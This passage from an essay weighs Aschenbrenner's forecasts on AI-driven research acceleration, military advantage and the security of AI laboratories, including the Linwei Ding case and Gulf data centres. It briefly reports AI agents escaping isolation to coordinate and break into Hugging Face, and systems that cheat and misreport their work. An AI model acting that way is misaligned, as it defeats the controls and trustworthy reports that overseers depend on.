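| 2026–27 | Engineering, with blind spots elsewhere | 1.5 to 2 times the old pace |
| 2027–28 | More than 90 per cent of the work | 3 times or more |
| 2028–29 | All of it | 10 times or more, then superintelligence |

### From algorithms to weapons

Aschenbrenner expects the speed-up to spread gradually outwards from AI research. In the interview, Patel imagined a company using its AGI only to make better AI researchers until a superintelligence emerged and took on the world. Aschenbrenner instead thought AI would first instruct factory workers through glasses and earphones, making any of them a skilled technician. He thinks robots would follow, because he regards robotics as mainly a software problem. Robots could then run physical experiments and build more robot factories. At that stage he expects a century of technological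 progress in less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner says that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be worth as much as the American-led coalition's twenty- to thirty-year lead in technology over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. According to *The Free World Must Prevail*, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

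To convert a lead in AI into a lead in military technology, multiply its length by how much faster than usual military technology is advancing. At ten times the usual pace, a two-year lead would equal twenty years of normal progress, the low end of the coalition's lead in the Gulf War. If testing and manufacturing limited the speed-up to a factor of three, two years would equal only six, and a country would need to be seven to ten years ahead to match the coalition's lead. A tenfold speed-up in AI research therefore isn't enough for Aschenbrenner's argument. He also needs a speed-up close to that in missiles, sensors and drones, which people have to build and test.

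He also thinks a few months might be enough, since an early superintelligence could disable an opponent's forces by hacking. Hacking is the most plausible fast route because it needs no factories. Chan and colleagues also use cyberspace as their example of where a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one.

### Would more researchers mean more progress?

Patel spent about forty minutes of the interview questioning the first stage. He began by saying that progress over the past century had not kept pace with the number of researchers. Aschenbrenner answered that numbers still matter. He said Switzerland would not overtake American science even if Patrick Collison, the co-founder of the payments company Stripe and a critic of how science is organised, became its dictator and gave it ideal institutions. Patel pointed to Bell Labs and Skunk Works, small groups that had achieved a great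 deal.

Aschenbrenner's better answer accepts that ideas get harder to find. Each improvement takes more research than the last, so keeping the same pace requires ever more researchers, which fits the century of history Patel cited. Patel asked why automated researchers would not simply keep the pace constant too. Aschenbrenner replied that a constant pace might take ten times the effort every four or five years, whereas automation would multiply the effort by 100,000 or a million. In the essay he calls it a "knife-edge assumption" that the extra effort would be exactly enough to hold progress steady. This refutes the claim that the pace would not change, but it is still unclear how much of the extra effort would be wasted, because no field has ever multiplied its workforce by anything like a million.

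Patel then asked why OpenAI did not hire everyone in the world with an IQ of 150, of whom there are hundreds of thousands. His own explanation was that they would be hard to manage, and he thought AIs would be too. Aschenbrenner said that most of these people would not become Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher behind several of its main advances, and that a laboratory trying to train 100,000 recruits would do no research. Patel replied that companies were already paying for data centres that would open in 2026, and asked why they would not also spend two years training people. Aschenbrenner answered that a company would need to train only one automated researcher and could then copy it. He said the copies would need no settling in, would not play office politics and would happily spend years checking a colleague's code.

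Copying does remove the need to train each AI researcher, but the copies still have to coordinate, and Patel was more persuasive on that point. He said people have practised working in teams for thousands of years, and most companies are still badly run. He also said it took decades after electricity arrived to reorganise factories around electric motors, and suspected that getting millions of AI researchers to work together could take as long. Aschenbrenner agreed that such delays are easy to underrate but thought AI research would mostly avoid them, since it requires no work in fields or coal mines. He also expected the copies to share what each one learned.

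An incident in July 2026 offers limited evidence on this question. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on roughly 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents set up a message board, coordinated through it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Large groups of AI systems can evidently organise themselves without managers, but a research director needs them to organise around the assigned task, which these agents did not do.

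By this point the two men disagreed mainly about timing. Patel questioned whether superintelligence could follow AGI within a year, but did not deny that it was possible. He also warned that new abilities tend to look more complete than they are. People shown GPT-4 ten years earlier, he said, would have expected it to automate half of all jobs. Aschenbrenner basically agreed and said the first automated engineers might only double the pace of progress.

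### Limits on experiments

Aschenbrenner calls computing power for experiments the most important bottleneck, and he acknowledged this constraint when Patel raised it. Researchers have to test their ideas for improving a model, and a million times more researchers would have no more chips to run those tests on.

Aschenbrenner answers in *From AGI to Superintelligence* that automated researchers could use the chips at least ten times as efficiently, which is all his forecast requires. Researchers usually test ideas at small scale and extrapolate. The first transformer, the design behind today's language models, was trained on only eight chips in a few days. By 2027, he estimated, a "small" experiment could be the size of GPT-4, and a leading company could run 100,000 of those a year. He also expected automated researchers to waste fewer runs. Colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding bugs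 and running only valuable experiments would cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. An intern told him that a senior colleague kept turning down experiments because he could already predict the results, and Aschenbrenner thought AI could learn to do the same.

James Bradbury, a friend of Aschenbrenner's, offered the objection that he found most compelling. Tens of thousands of academics study machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the laboratories produce most of the progress at the frontier. If research effort were what mattered, the academics should contribute more, so Bradbury concluded that they lack the chips. Aschenbrenner replied that only a few thousand of them are comparable in quality, that many had been working on the wrong problems, and that none of them know the laboratories' unpublished methods. All of that is reasonable,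 but it doesn't show that chips are unimportant. (He adds a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI without pulling ahead.)

Economists measure diminishing returns to research with a number, r, which is roughly how many times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. When AI does the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. If r is above 1, those researchers more than double efficiency again, and each round comes faster than the last. If r is below 1, the process gradually dies away.

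Aschenbrenner roughly estimated r at about 2, because efficiency had improved a hundredfold in four years while the effective research staff of a leading laboratory had grown perhaps tenfold. A more careful study by Ho and Whitfill found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues, who cite that study, calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

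However, Aschenbrenner credits people with all the progress in his estimate. On his own trend of half an OOM a year, the computing power of the largest training runs also grew a hundredfold in those four years, and if experiments grew with it, the extra chips may explain much of the progress. Chan and colleagues consider this unsettled, but say the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at a much larger scale, though researchers can already extrapolate from very small ones in some cases.

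Training runs also take time, currently three months or more for the largest. Aschenbrenner suggests doing only a handful during the intelligence explosion, each a bigger jump than usual, or giving up one of the five orders of magnitude of extra efficiency to finish a run in days. The companies could also keep improving a single model after its main training run, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

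### AI doing AI research in 2025 and 2026

The laboratories' own reports support the first step of the mechanism. Chan and colleagues cite three companies that say their staff now use AI for almost all coding and much else. They also cite cases in which AI systems found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research and, in some settings, predicted more accurately which research ideas would work. The prediction result matters because Aschenbrenner's argument relies on better judgement to make up for scarce chips.

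Writing code is only part of research, though, and the rest limits the gain. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26 per cent of its AI research and development. If Claude did that share instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, and only full automation would remove the limit. The calculation is crude, since AI also helps with the work that people lead. But it explains why Aschenbrenner puts so much weight on automating the whole job, and why a rapid rise in the automated share can bring only a small speed-up until the last part is automated.

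An outside test, PostTrainBench, shows the same quick improvement in one stage of development. It measures how well an AI system can improve a freely available model through further training. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reports that the score rose from 9.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to 23.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, the leader when the test was introduced in March 2026. In August a system called Locus, which runs on Claude Opus 5, scored 44.7 per cent, against 34.1 per cent for Opus 5 alone. With more computing power, Locus also produced models that beat the developers' own tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model. The test gives an AI system a clear target and a number to raise, which is the easiest kind of research to automate. Locus's result with more computing power shows that chips still mattered.

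The systems also fail in ways that would matter in an unsupervised laboratory. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days, and that current systems sometimes ignore instructions, cheat and misreport what they have done.

The best evidence on the feedback loop comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which models the ways in which better AI speeds up the making of still better AI. The paper uses the elasticity of each link in a loop, which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop shows whether it sustains itself. If a 10 per cent improvement leads to a further 5 per cent, the next round brings 2.5 per cent and the effect fades, whereas a further 11 per cent would make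 each round larger than the one before. From a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be strengthening.

Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close to it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, put the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. His estimate is not independent, since he co-wrote the September paper and his company sells these systems, but he said he was reluctant to believe it.

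More data may not end the argument soon. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, experts disagree about whether progress will accelerate or level off because they start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Both views are consistent with rising automation for a while, so a sceptic who expects the last tenth of AI research work to hold up progress would predict the same figures for 2026 as Aschenbrenner. A clear sign of acceleration would be algorithmic efficiency improving much faster than half an order of magnitude a year.

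### Getting from laboratories to armies

This evidence doesn't cover the second stage, in which faster AI research becomes military power. Chan and colleagues allow for long delays even after AI becomes superhuman in general. Scientists still have to run experiments, manufacturers have to set up supplies of unusual materials, and both have to comply with regulations. A system doing AI research can try a change and see the result quickly, but feedback in biology is slower and costs more, and the same is surely true of a new submarine detector.

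The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers have risen more by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their whole economies than by inventing them first. He cites the late nineteenth century, when Germany led in chemicals but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and standardised parts through ordinary factories. On this view, a two-year lead in the laboratory matters less than having enough engineers, managers and soldiers who can use the technology.

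OpenAI similarly argues in a paper on international security that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often moved the balance of power more than particular weapons. This supports Aschenbrenner's belief that AI matters a great deal, since AI is a general-purpose technology. But it counts against his timetable, because such shifts usually take decades.

The Gulf War is a case of diffusion, since the coalition had spent years buying its weapons and training crews to use them. Its lead was in trained, equipped armies as well as in weapon designs. Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence can also spread new technology, because automated workers need no retraining and AI could guide unskilled people in factories until robots took over. He also expects rivalry to push armed forces into adopting AI faster than hospitals or law firms would. That is probably right,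 but countries would still have to build the factories.

The value of a lead depends heavily on how quickly those factories multiply. Aschenbrenner suggests the economy could grow by 30 per cent a year or more, possibly doubling several times a year. At 30 per cent, a two-year head start would make an economy 1.7 times as large. That is a big advantage, but America already has a larger one over many countries it cannot simply command. If output doubled twice a year, the same head start would make the economy sixteen times as large. Aschenbrenner has no data favouring the faster case, only the argument that robots would remove the labour shortage that holds factories back today.

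The American monopoly on atomic bombs is one test of whether sole possession of a revolutionary weapon brings "complete dominance", as Aschenbrenner puts it in *The Free World Must Prevail*. The monopoly lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, and in that time the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had few bombs at first and little wish to start another war. The comparison is imperfect because superintelligence would improve many weapons at once. But a lead of a year or two lasts only until the rival goes through the same acceleration, and a leading country that will not use force in that time may gain much less than he expects.

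Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to turning a short lead into decisive power. Aschenbrenner argues that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, that millions of tiny drones could sabotage missile launchers, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. As a sign of what superior defences can do, he cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which Israel and its allies stopped 99 per cent of about 300 missiles. At that rate three would still get through, and with nuclear warheads they might destroy three cities. A disarming attack would have to find nearly every weapon at almost the same moment, without a full rehearsal, and a president would have to trust in advance that it would work. Meanwhile, the opponent could build more warheads, move them more often or prepare to launch at the first warning, none of which requires superintelligence.

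His own argument about computing power in the Middle East supports the same conclusion. He told Patel that a state with a third of America's computing power could run 33 million automated scientists, which might be enough to invent terrible new biological weapons. Such a rival could threaten the leader with these weapons even after losing all its submarines, unless the leader stopped it first.

However, Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could prompt rivals to threaten or take pre-emptive action. A government deciding whether to strike would have only a forecast of the other side's progress to go on, so it could act on a lead that isn't real.

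## How easily could China or another state take the laboratories' secrets, models or computers?

A lead of a year or two disappears if a rival copies the work behind it. In *Lock Down the Labs*, one of the essays in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that American laboratories in 2024 guarded that work so badly that they were in effect giving it to the Chinese state. He thinks a foreign government could take algorithmic secrets, model weights or computing clusters.

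### What a thief would gain

Aschenbrenner considers the secrets the most urgent problem. He estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude, or about threefold, each year. At that rate, a laboratory with two years of unpublished methods could get as much out of its chips as a rival without those methods could get from ten times as many, and four years of methods would give a hundredfold advantage. A RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), broadly supports his rate. It estimates that better algorithms halve the computing power needed about every eight months, which would give an eightfold advantage after two years and a 64-fold advantage after four.

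These multiples are the most that secrecy could be worth, because they assume that the rival's own researchers discover nothing in the meantime. Aschenbrenner thought this assumption might hold because he expected the American laboratories to get around the shortage of training text within a year or two, and Chinese companies to stay stuck at that "data wall" unless they stole the solution.

Model weights become more worth stealing as models improve. A state that stole GPT-4 in 2024 would have gained a chatbot that was soon out of date. If it stole a model able to do AI research, it could run millions of copies and start its own intelligence explosion, even if it had been far behind. Aschenbrenner says this scenario worries him most. He wanted companies to start protecting weights immediately because the work takes years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief can also use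 the weights to work out some of a laboratory's secret methods.

Clusters become a danger when American companies build them in countries whose governments might seize them. He had the Gulf monarchies in mind.

### The evidence he offered

Aschenbrenner thought Google probably had the best security of any company building advanced AI. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set out security levels from 0 to 4, and only level 4 would give it a chance against a major state's best efforts. According to Aschenbrenner, DeepMind put itself at level 0. He implied to Patel that start-ups had even weaker security.

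His other example from Google was Linwei Ding, an engineer whom American prosecutors had charged three months earlier with stealing AI trade secrets. According to the indictment, Ding pasted confidential files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account, and nobody noticed at the time.

The essay also quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already downloading all American AI research every night. Aschenbrenner, however, documents no theft by the Chinese state from an AI laboratory. He relies instead on what intelligence agencies have done to other targets, such as planting faults in software updates and stealing 22 million security-clearance files from the American government. It is reasonable to infer that they could do the same to a young company, but he had little evidence on whether they had done so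 by 2024.

### Can a state steal know-how?

Patel doubted that China would gain much from theft. If the next big idea was simple enough to write on a napkin, he asked why Chinese researchers would not think of it themselves. If it depended on the intuition of someone like Alec Radford, copying the code would not transfer it. China also uses somewhat different chips, so its engineers would have to rewrite any code they stole.

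Aschenbrenner divided the know-how into three kinds. The first is the basic approach, which anyone can explain in a minute, for example that a model learns by predicting the next word of internet text. The second is the many details needed to make the approach work, which he thought were worth stealing. The third is the practical engineering of very large training runs, which people mostly learn by doing, and he expected China to manage this without help. Patel asked why China could work out the engineering but not the next method. Aschenbrenner said "I don't know" and told a story about graphite.

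Aschenbrenner, following Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, says that choosing heavy water over graphite doomed the German atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi, working in the United States, measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it could probably sustain a nuclear chain reaction. His colleague Leo Szilard begged him not to publish. Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe got the same measurement wrong and concluded that graphite would not work. Because Fermi's result was unpublished, the German project could not use it to correct Bothe's error, and it chose heavy water, which was scarce.

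The story shows that secrecy can leave a rival's mistake uncorrected. It is weaker evidence that secrecy stops a competent rival, since Germany would have had the right answer if Bothe had measured correctly. Historians also dispute how much his error mattered. Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, argues that German officials learned that impurities had spoiled the measurement but thought pure graphite would cost too much.

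Patel replied with another bomb story from Rhodes. Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, ordered Soviet scientists to copy the American design although they believed they had a better one. Patel took this to mean that scientists in different countries tend to reach the same results, just as several people invented the light bulb at about the same time. But the story also supports Aschenbrenner's argument, because theft gave Beria a design that he knew would explode. Even a rival with its own ideas may benefit from stealing a method if that saves it from trying ideas that fail.

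Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly agree with each man. They accept that much of the knowledge is in people's heads, but they think this makes it harder to protect, because the most valuable insights are often simple enough to pass on in a conversation. The experts they consulted judged that even the least capable attackers could realistically get secrets from people. A state can also hire the people who have this knowledge. Aschenbrenner says friends told him that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed almost everyone named on Google's paper about its Gemini model to offer them senior jobs. Recruiting like this is legal, and better computer security would not prevent it.

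### DeepSeek as a test

Aschenbrenner had said that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and learns from its successes, was probably part of the breakthrough that America should keep secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it said it had trained this way. It did not publish the details, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. About four months later DeepSeek released R1, which in DeepSeek's own tests performed about as well as o1 in mathematics and programming.

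DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights and published a paper on how it trained the model. The basic method is simple enough to describe in a few sentences. DeepSeek gave the model problems with answers that a computer could check, such as mathematics questions, and reinforced the attempts that reached the right answer. In an early version, DeepSeek used no human-written examples of reasoning at this stage, and the model still learned to recheck its work.

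There is no public evidence that DeepSeek stole the method, though a successful theft might leave none. The company had already shown that it could invent methods of its own in May 2024, a month before the essays appeared, when it published a new way to reduce the memory a model needs while it answers. This does not fit Aschenbrenner's remark to Patel that China had good models because its companies used open-source code such as Meta's Llama.

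At half an order of magnitude a year, four months of better methods are worth a factor of about 1.5, far less than Aschenbrenner's 10 or 100. He could fairly answer that nobody had locked down the laboratories, so R1 does not show how long a well-kept secret would last. He had also predicted that the key breakthroughs would leak to China within one or two years, and a Chinese company had one within eight months. His theory and Patel's both predict that China will keep up while security is poor. The theories differ on methods that the American companies neither publish nor describe, and R1 is a weak test of those because OpenAI had told everyone where to look in its announcement.

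### Copying a model by asking it questions

Another kind of copying, called distillation, has since become a concern for American companies. A developer sends another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese competitors of using distillation to reproduce their models' abilities cheaply, according to *USA* (2026), a report in the Polish newspaper Nasz Dziennik. The report adds that the legal status of distillation is less clear than that of stealing trade secrets.

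In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed only about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek. If they averaged a thousand tokens each, they would total 150 million tokens, about a hundred-thousandth of the text DeepSeek said it had used to train V3, the model underlying R1. A small amount of well-chosen material can matter a great deal late in training, but it could not have replaced the rest of the work. DeepSeek has said that its web text contained answers generated by OpenAI's models but that it did not copy them deliberately. The American and Chinese companies both have a commercial interest in the dispute.

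Aschenbrenner's list of threats covers secrets and weights but not distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of another company's model. Distillation also creates a conflict between two parts of his forecast, because he expects a mass market to pay for the giant clusters, and a company with millions of customers can't keep its model's answers secret. But copying the answers doesn't reveal how the model was trained, so distillation could keep China close behind without helping it take the lead.

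### The case of Linwei Ding

By 2026 the courts had examined Aschenbrenner's main example of theft, the case of Linwei Ding. Ding moved to the United States in 2010 and joined Google in 2019. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he uploaded Google's files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. At trial, prosecutors presented evidence on more than 2,000 pages covering the design of Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models. Reports of the case mention no model weights or unpublished training methods.

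While working at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document in which he promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. He also applied to a Chinese government programme for attracting technical talent. According to prosecutors, an intern used his Google badge to make him seem to be at the office while he was in China promoting the company.

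In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Espionage is the more serious charge and requires that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling, which called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months in prison and called the same conduct "systematic" and "brazen".

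The US Justice Department has appealed against the ruling on espionage, and on 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese firms, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The State Department said MiraclePlus, a start-up investor, had bought a stake in Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denied investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

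The case supports Aschenbrenner's claim that security was poor. A single employee, apparently without much skill, took files for about a year from the company Aschenbrenner thought had the best protection. The court record so far describes a man who wanted to get rich from his employer's designs, which is a risk for any company with valuable secrets. It doesn't show that the Chinese state ran the theft.

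### How good is the laboratories' security?

The month before Aschenbrenner's essay, RAND published the study he recommends as the best public account of the problem. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, describe 38 ways in which someone might steal weights, and warn that in most cases a company's weakness to just one could be enough. They count about a dozen that states could probably use but criminals could not. They then define five security levels, according to the attackers that a company could expect to keep out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later applied the same scale to algorithmic secrets:

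| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures for protecting secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security practice |
| 2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | Good industry practice |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal staff | Programmes to detect insiders, separate networks, checks on suppliers |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states | Isolated buildings, government-standard vetting, limits on travel |
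| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations | Stricter versions of the same, perhaps with government help |

Ding was a disloyal employee, which makes him a level 3 threat. Level 5 is the relevant level if Aschenbrenner is right that AGI would become the first priority of every intelligence agency. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that nobody could yet defend a model connected to the internet against a level 5 attack, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and install. On that estimate, work begun in 2024 would finish around 2029, two years after Aschenbrenner's date for AGI.

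More recent estimates put most laboratories at around RAND's level 2 or 3. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, places most of them between the two levels, while the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at about 3. A leader of the SL5 Task Force, about 40 people from across the industry who are preparing for level 5, estimated in a talk called *Security* that most laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving on to level 3. These are personal judgements, not audits. Aschenbrenner equated DeepMind's level 0 with RAND's level 1, so by these estimates the industry has improved by one or two levels but is still well short of being able to stop a determined state.

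The companies' promises are consistent with that. Anthropic says it has adopted a security standard that protects it against most attackers trying to steal its models' weights. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter critical of the laboratories' safety plans, points out that the standard explicitly excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. It also complains that DeepMind describes its planned responses only as recommendations. Specialists were still working out what the highest security level, level 5, should involve in May 2026, when Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

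Aschenbrenner was therefore right that the laboratories' security did not match what they said they were building. His prediction that the secrets would "promptly leak" is much harder to check. The public record to late 2026 contains a case involving an engineer at Google, accusations of distillation and a hacker's reported entry into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. Successful spies keep their thefts secret, so this record would look much the same whether China had taken nearly everything or very little.

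### From hedge-fund secrecy to a guarded site

Aschenbrenner's first remedy is for companies to limit who knows their secrets, which they could do by themselves. He points to quantitative trading firms, many of which have kept their advantage for years even though an employee could give away their mathematical strategies in an hour's conversation. He thinks only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the important details of any particular breakthrough, so the company could vet those people, watch them closely and keep the details from everyone else. Nevo and colleagues similarly recommend keeping model weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access. They thought companies could carry out most of their urgent recommendations within about a year.

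Aschenbrenner expected the laboratories to need much stronger security once China understood what was at stake. Data centres would have no connection to outside networks and would be guarded like military bases. Researchers would need security clearances, work in sealed rooms like those governments use for classified material, and get several people's approval before running code. They would also have less freedom to leave. He wanted the same protection for the clusters that serve customers, because these would also hold the model weights. A security expert told him that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if this were its top priority, and that only something close to a government project would reduce the chance below 10 per cent.

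Keeping models at an isolated site is difficult to combine with a business, because customers reach them through the internet. Nevo and colleagues thought nobody could protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states. A company could keep its best model inside the isolated site and sell a weaker one, but the best model would earn nothing directly. Aschenbrenner doesn't explain how the clusters would pay for themselves under these rules.

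Aschenbrenner's own list of intelligence successes also gives reason to doubt that a guarded site would be secure. It includes a state's sabotage of an isolated nuclear facility and the theft of the American government's clearance files. He concedes that the government's record is imperfect, but argues that companies lack the knowledge and legal powers to do better. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report that takes his scenario seriously, adds that a national project using the parts now available could bring Chinese-made components with hidden weaknesses into its data centres, and that the United States would need years to replace those suppliers.

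### What security costs

Some people told Aschenbrenner that strict security would slow American research too much. He answers that working at 90 per cent speed and keeping the lead is better than working at full speed and having everything stolen. He describes security as a collective action problem, in which no laboratory wants to slow down unless its competitors do too.

His answer depends on how long a secret would last if nobody stole it. A laboratory that works at 90 per cent speed for four years loses nearly five months of progress. That is worthwhile if secrecy protects a two-year lead. But if Chinese companies can reproduce a new method in about four months without stealing it, as DeepSeek may have done, the slowdown uses up the whole lead. His argument is much stronger for weights, because no rival can quickly reproduce a finished model independently, and because guarding a file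 interferes less with research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict more with productivity for secrets than for weights, since the rules have to cover conversations, documents and travel.

*Lock Down the Labs* treats a long lead as time to make superintelligence safe. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that security good enough to stop a state would greatly slow all of a laboratory's work, including safety research. Such security may still be worthwhile, but it would improve safety less than the length of the lead suggests.

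Another objection is that better security would encourage a race. Jordan argues in *Peter Jordan's Quick takes* that if anyone could easily steal any model, few would try to train one, because paying to do so would bring no advantage. Protecting the laboratories would restore the reward. But the leading companies invested hundreds of billions of dollars while their security was poor. They earn money by serving customers, and a foreign spy agency with a copy of the weights does not take those customers away. Theft would have to become far more common before it discouraged this investment.

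Aschenbrenner hardly discusses how many researchers laboratories could lose by vetting staff. MacroPolo, an American think tank, estimated from 2022 data that 38 per cent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had first degrees from China, slightly more than had them from the United States. American security clearances generally go only to citizens. A laboratory that let only cleared people see its best work could lose a large part of its research staff, and some of them would probably take what they knew to competitors abroad.

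Suspicion of Chinese-born scientists has harmed the United States before. In 1950 the government withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, because it suspected him of communist sympathies. It held him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the development of the country's missiles. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, after critics said it had cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese origin.

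In Ding's case, Google could have looked at his year of large uploads, his two undisclosed positions at other companies and the use of his badge while he was abroad, without considering where he was born. Checks on behaviour would also catch an American employee who sold secrets, whom a check on nationality would miss.

Working with officials carries risks, because intelligence agencies that vet a laboratory's staff and guard its buildings also gain some power over who works there and what it may publish. The forum post on securing weights recommends a partnership between companies and government despite such risks, because companies have too little reason to pay for level 5 themselves. Levels 1 to 3 are much less contentious, since companies can reach them without giving officials this power.

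### Clusters in the Gulf

Patel and Aschenbrenner discussed the risk that a state could seize computers on its territory. In 2024 American companies were discussing building large data centres in the Middle East, where governments had money and could approve power stations quickly. Aschenbrenner asked whether anyone would have put the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates. A host government could copy a model's weights more easily than a foreign spy could, and might pass them to China. It could also take over the buildings. Even if it did neither, he thought the possibility of either would give its rulers influence over how the world used AGI.

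He then supposed that the Gulf states had a quarter of the computing capacity and seized it. The United States would have three times as much, which he did not think was enough. Patel wondered why the ratio would matter if an intelligence explosion needs only some minimum number of automated researchers. His objection strengthens Aschenbrenner's case, because a state with a third of America's capacity might well be above the minimum. A factor of three is also only about half an order of magnitude, or one year of algorithmic progress at the usual pace, so a state that had seized the chips and was a year ahead in methods would be level with the United States.

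The ratio of three to one would grow, however, because the stock of seized chips would be fixed, while Aschenbrenner expects the largest clusters to grow tenfold every two years. If total American capacity grew that fast and nobody sold the other side more chips, the ratio would be 30 to 1 after two years. Seizure would therefore be decisive only if it came just before or during an intelligence explosion that was over within months. Aschenbrenner expects one that fast, so his argument about the Gulf depends on it, as does his argument about the value of a lead.

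Aschenbrenner raised the usual defence of such deals, that the Gulf states will go to China if America refuses them. He saw some merit in it, and proposed that a small group of democracies build AGI and share some of its benefits with a wider group that included dictatorships. The UAE, for example, could use AI products and run older models. He was suspicious of the argument partly because several people had told him that OpenAI's leaders once planned to start a bidding war for AGI between the American, Chinese and Russian governments. This is hearsay, as he had not seen the memo about the plan.

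The American government has since taken the opposite position. During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus there that would eventually use 5 GW. OpenAI said it would take part in a 1 GW cluster on the site, with 200 MW due to open in 2026. Saudi Arabia's new state AI company, Humain, agreed to buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed Humain and G42, the main Emirati AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, provided they met security and reporting rules.

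The quantities were still far below his scenario. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi is about a fifth of the power of Colossus 2, the largest single data centre operating in September 2026, and far less than a quarter of the world's capacity. The full 5 GW would be half the power of the 10 GW cluster he expected in 2028. The Commerce Department has said that American companies will run the data centres on the campus, which makes quiet theft harder. But the buildings would still be in the UAE, and the companies' staff could not stop soldiers from taking them.

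The deals have also given the United States some influence over its hosts. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Aschenbrenner worried about the Gulf states' ties to China, and in this case American investment weakened them. The United States can also stop selling new chips to a government that misbehaves. That threat is serious as long as chips go out of date quickly and the host expects to need the next generation.

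## Why did OpenAI fire him?

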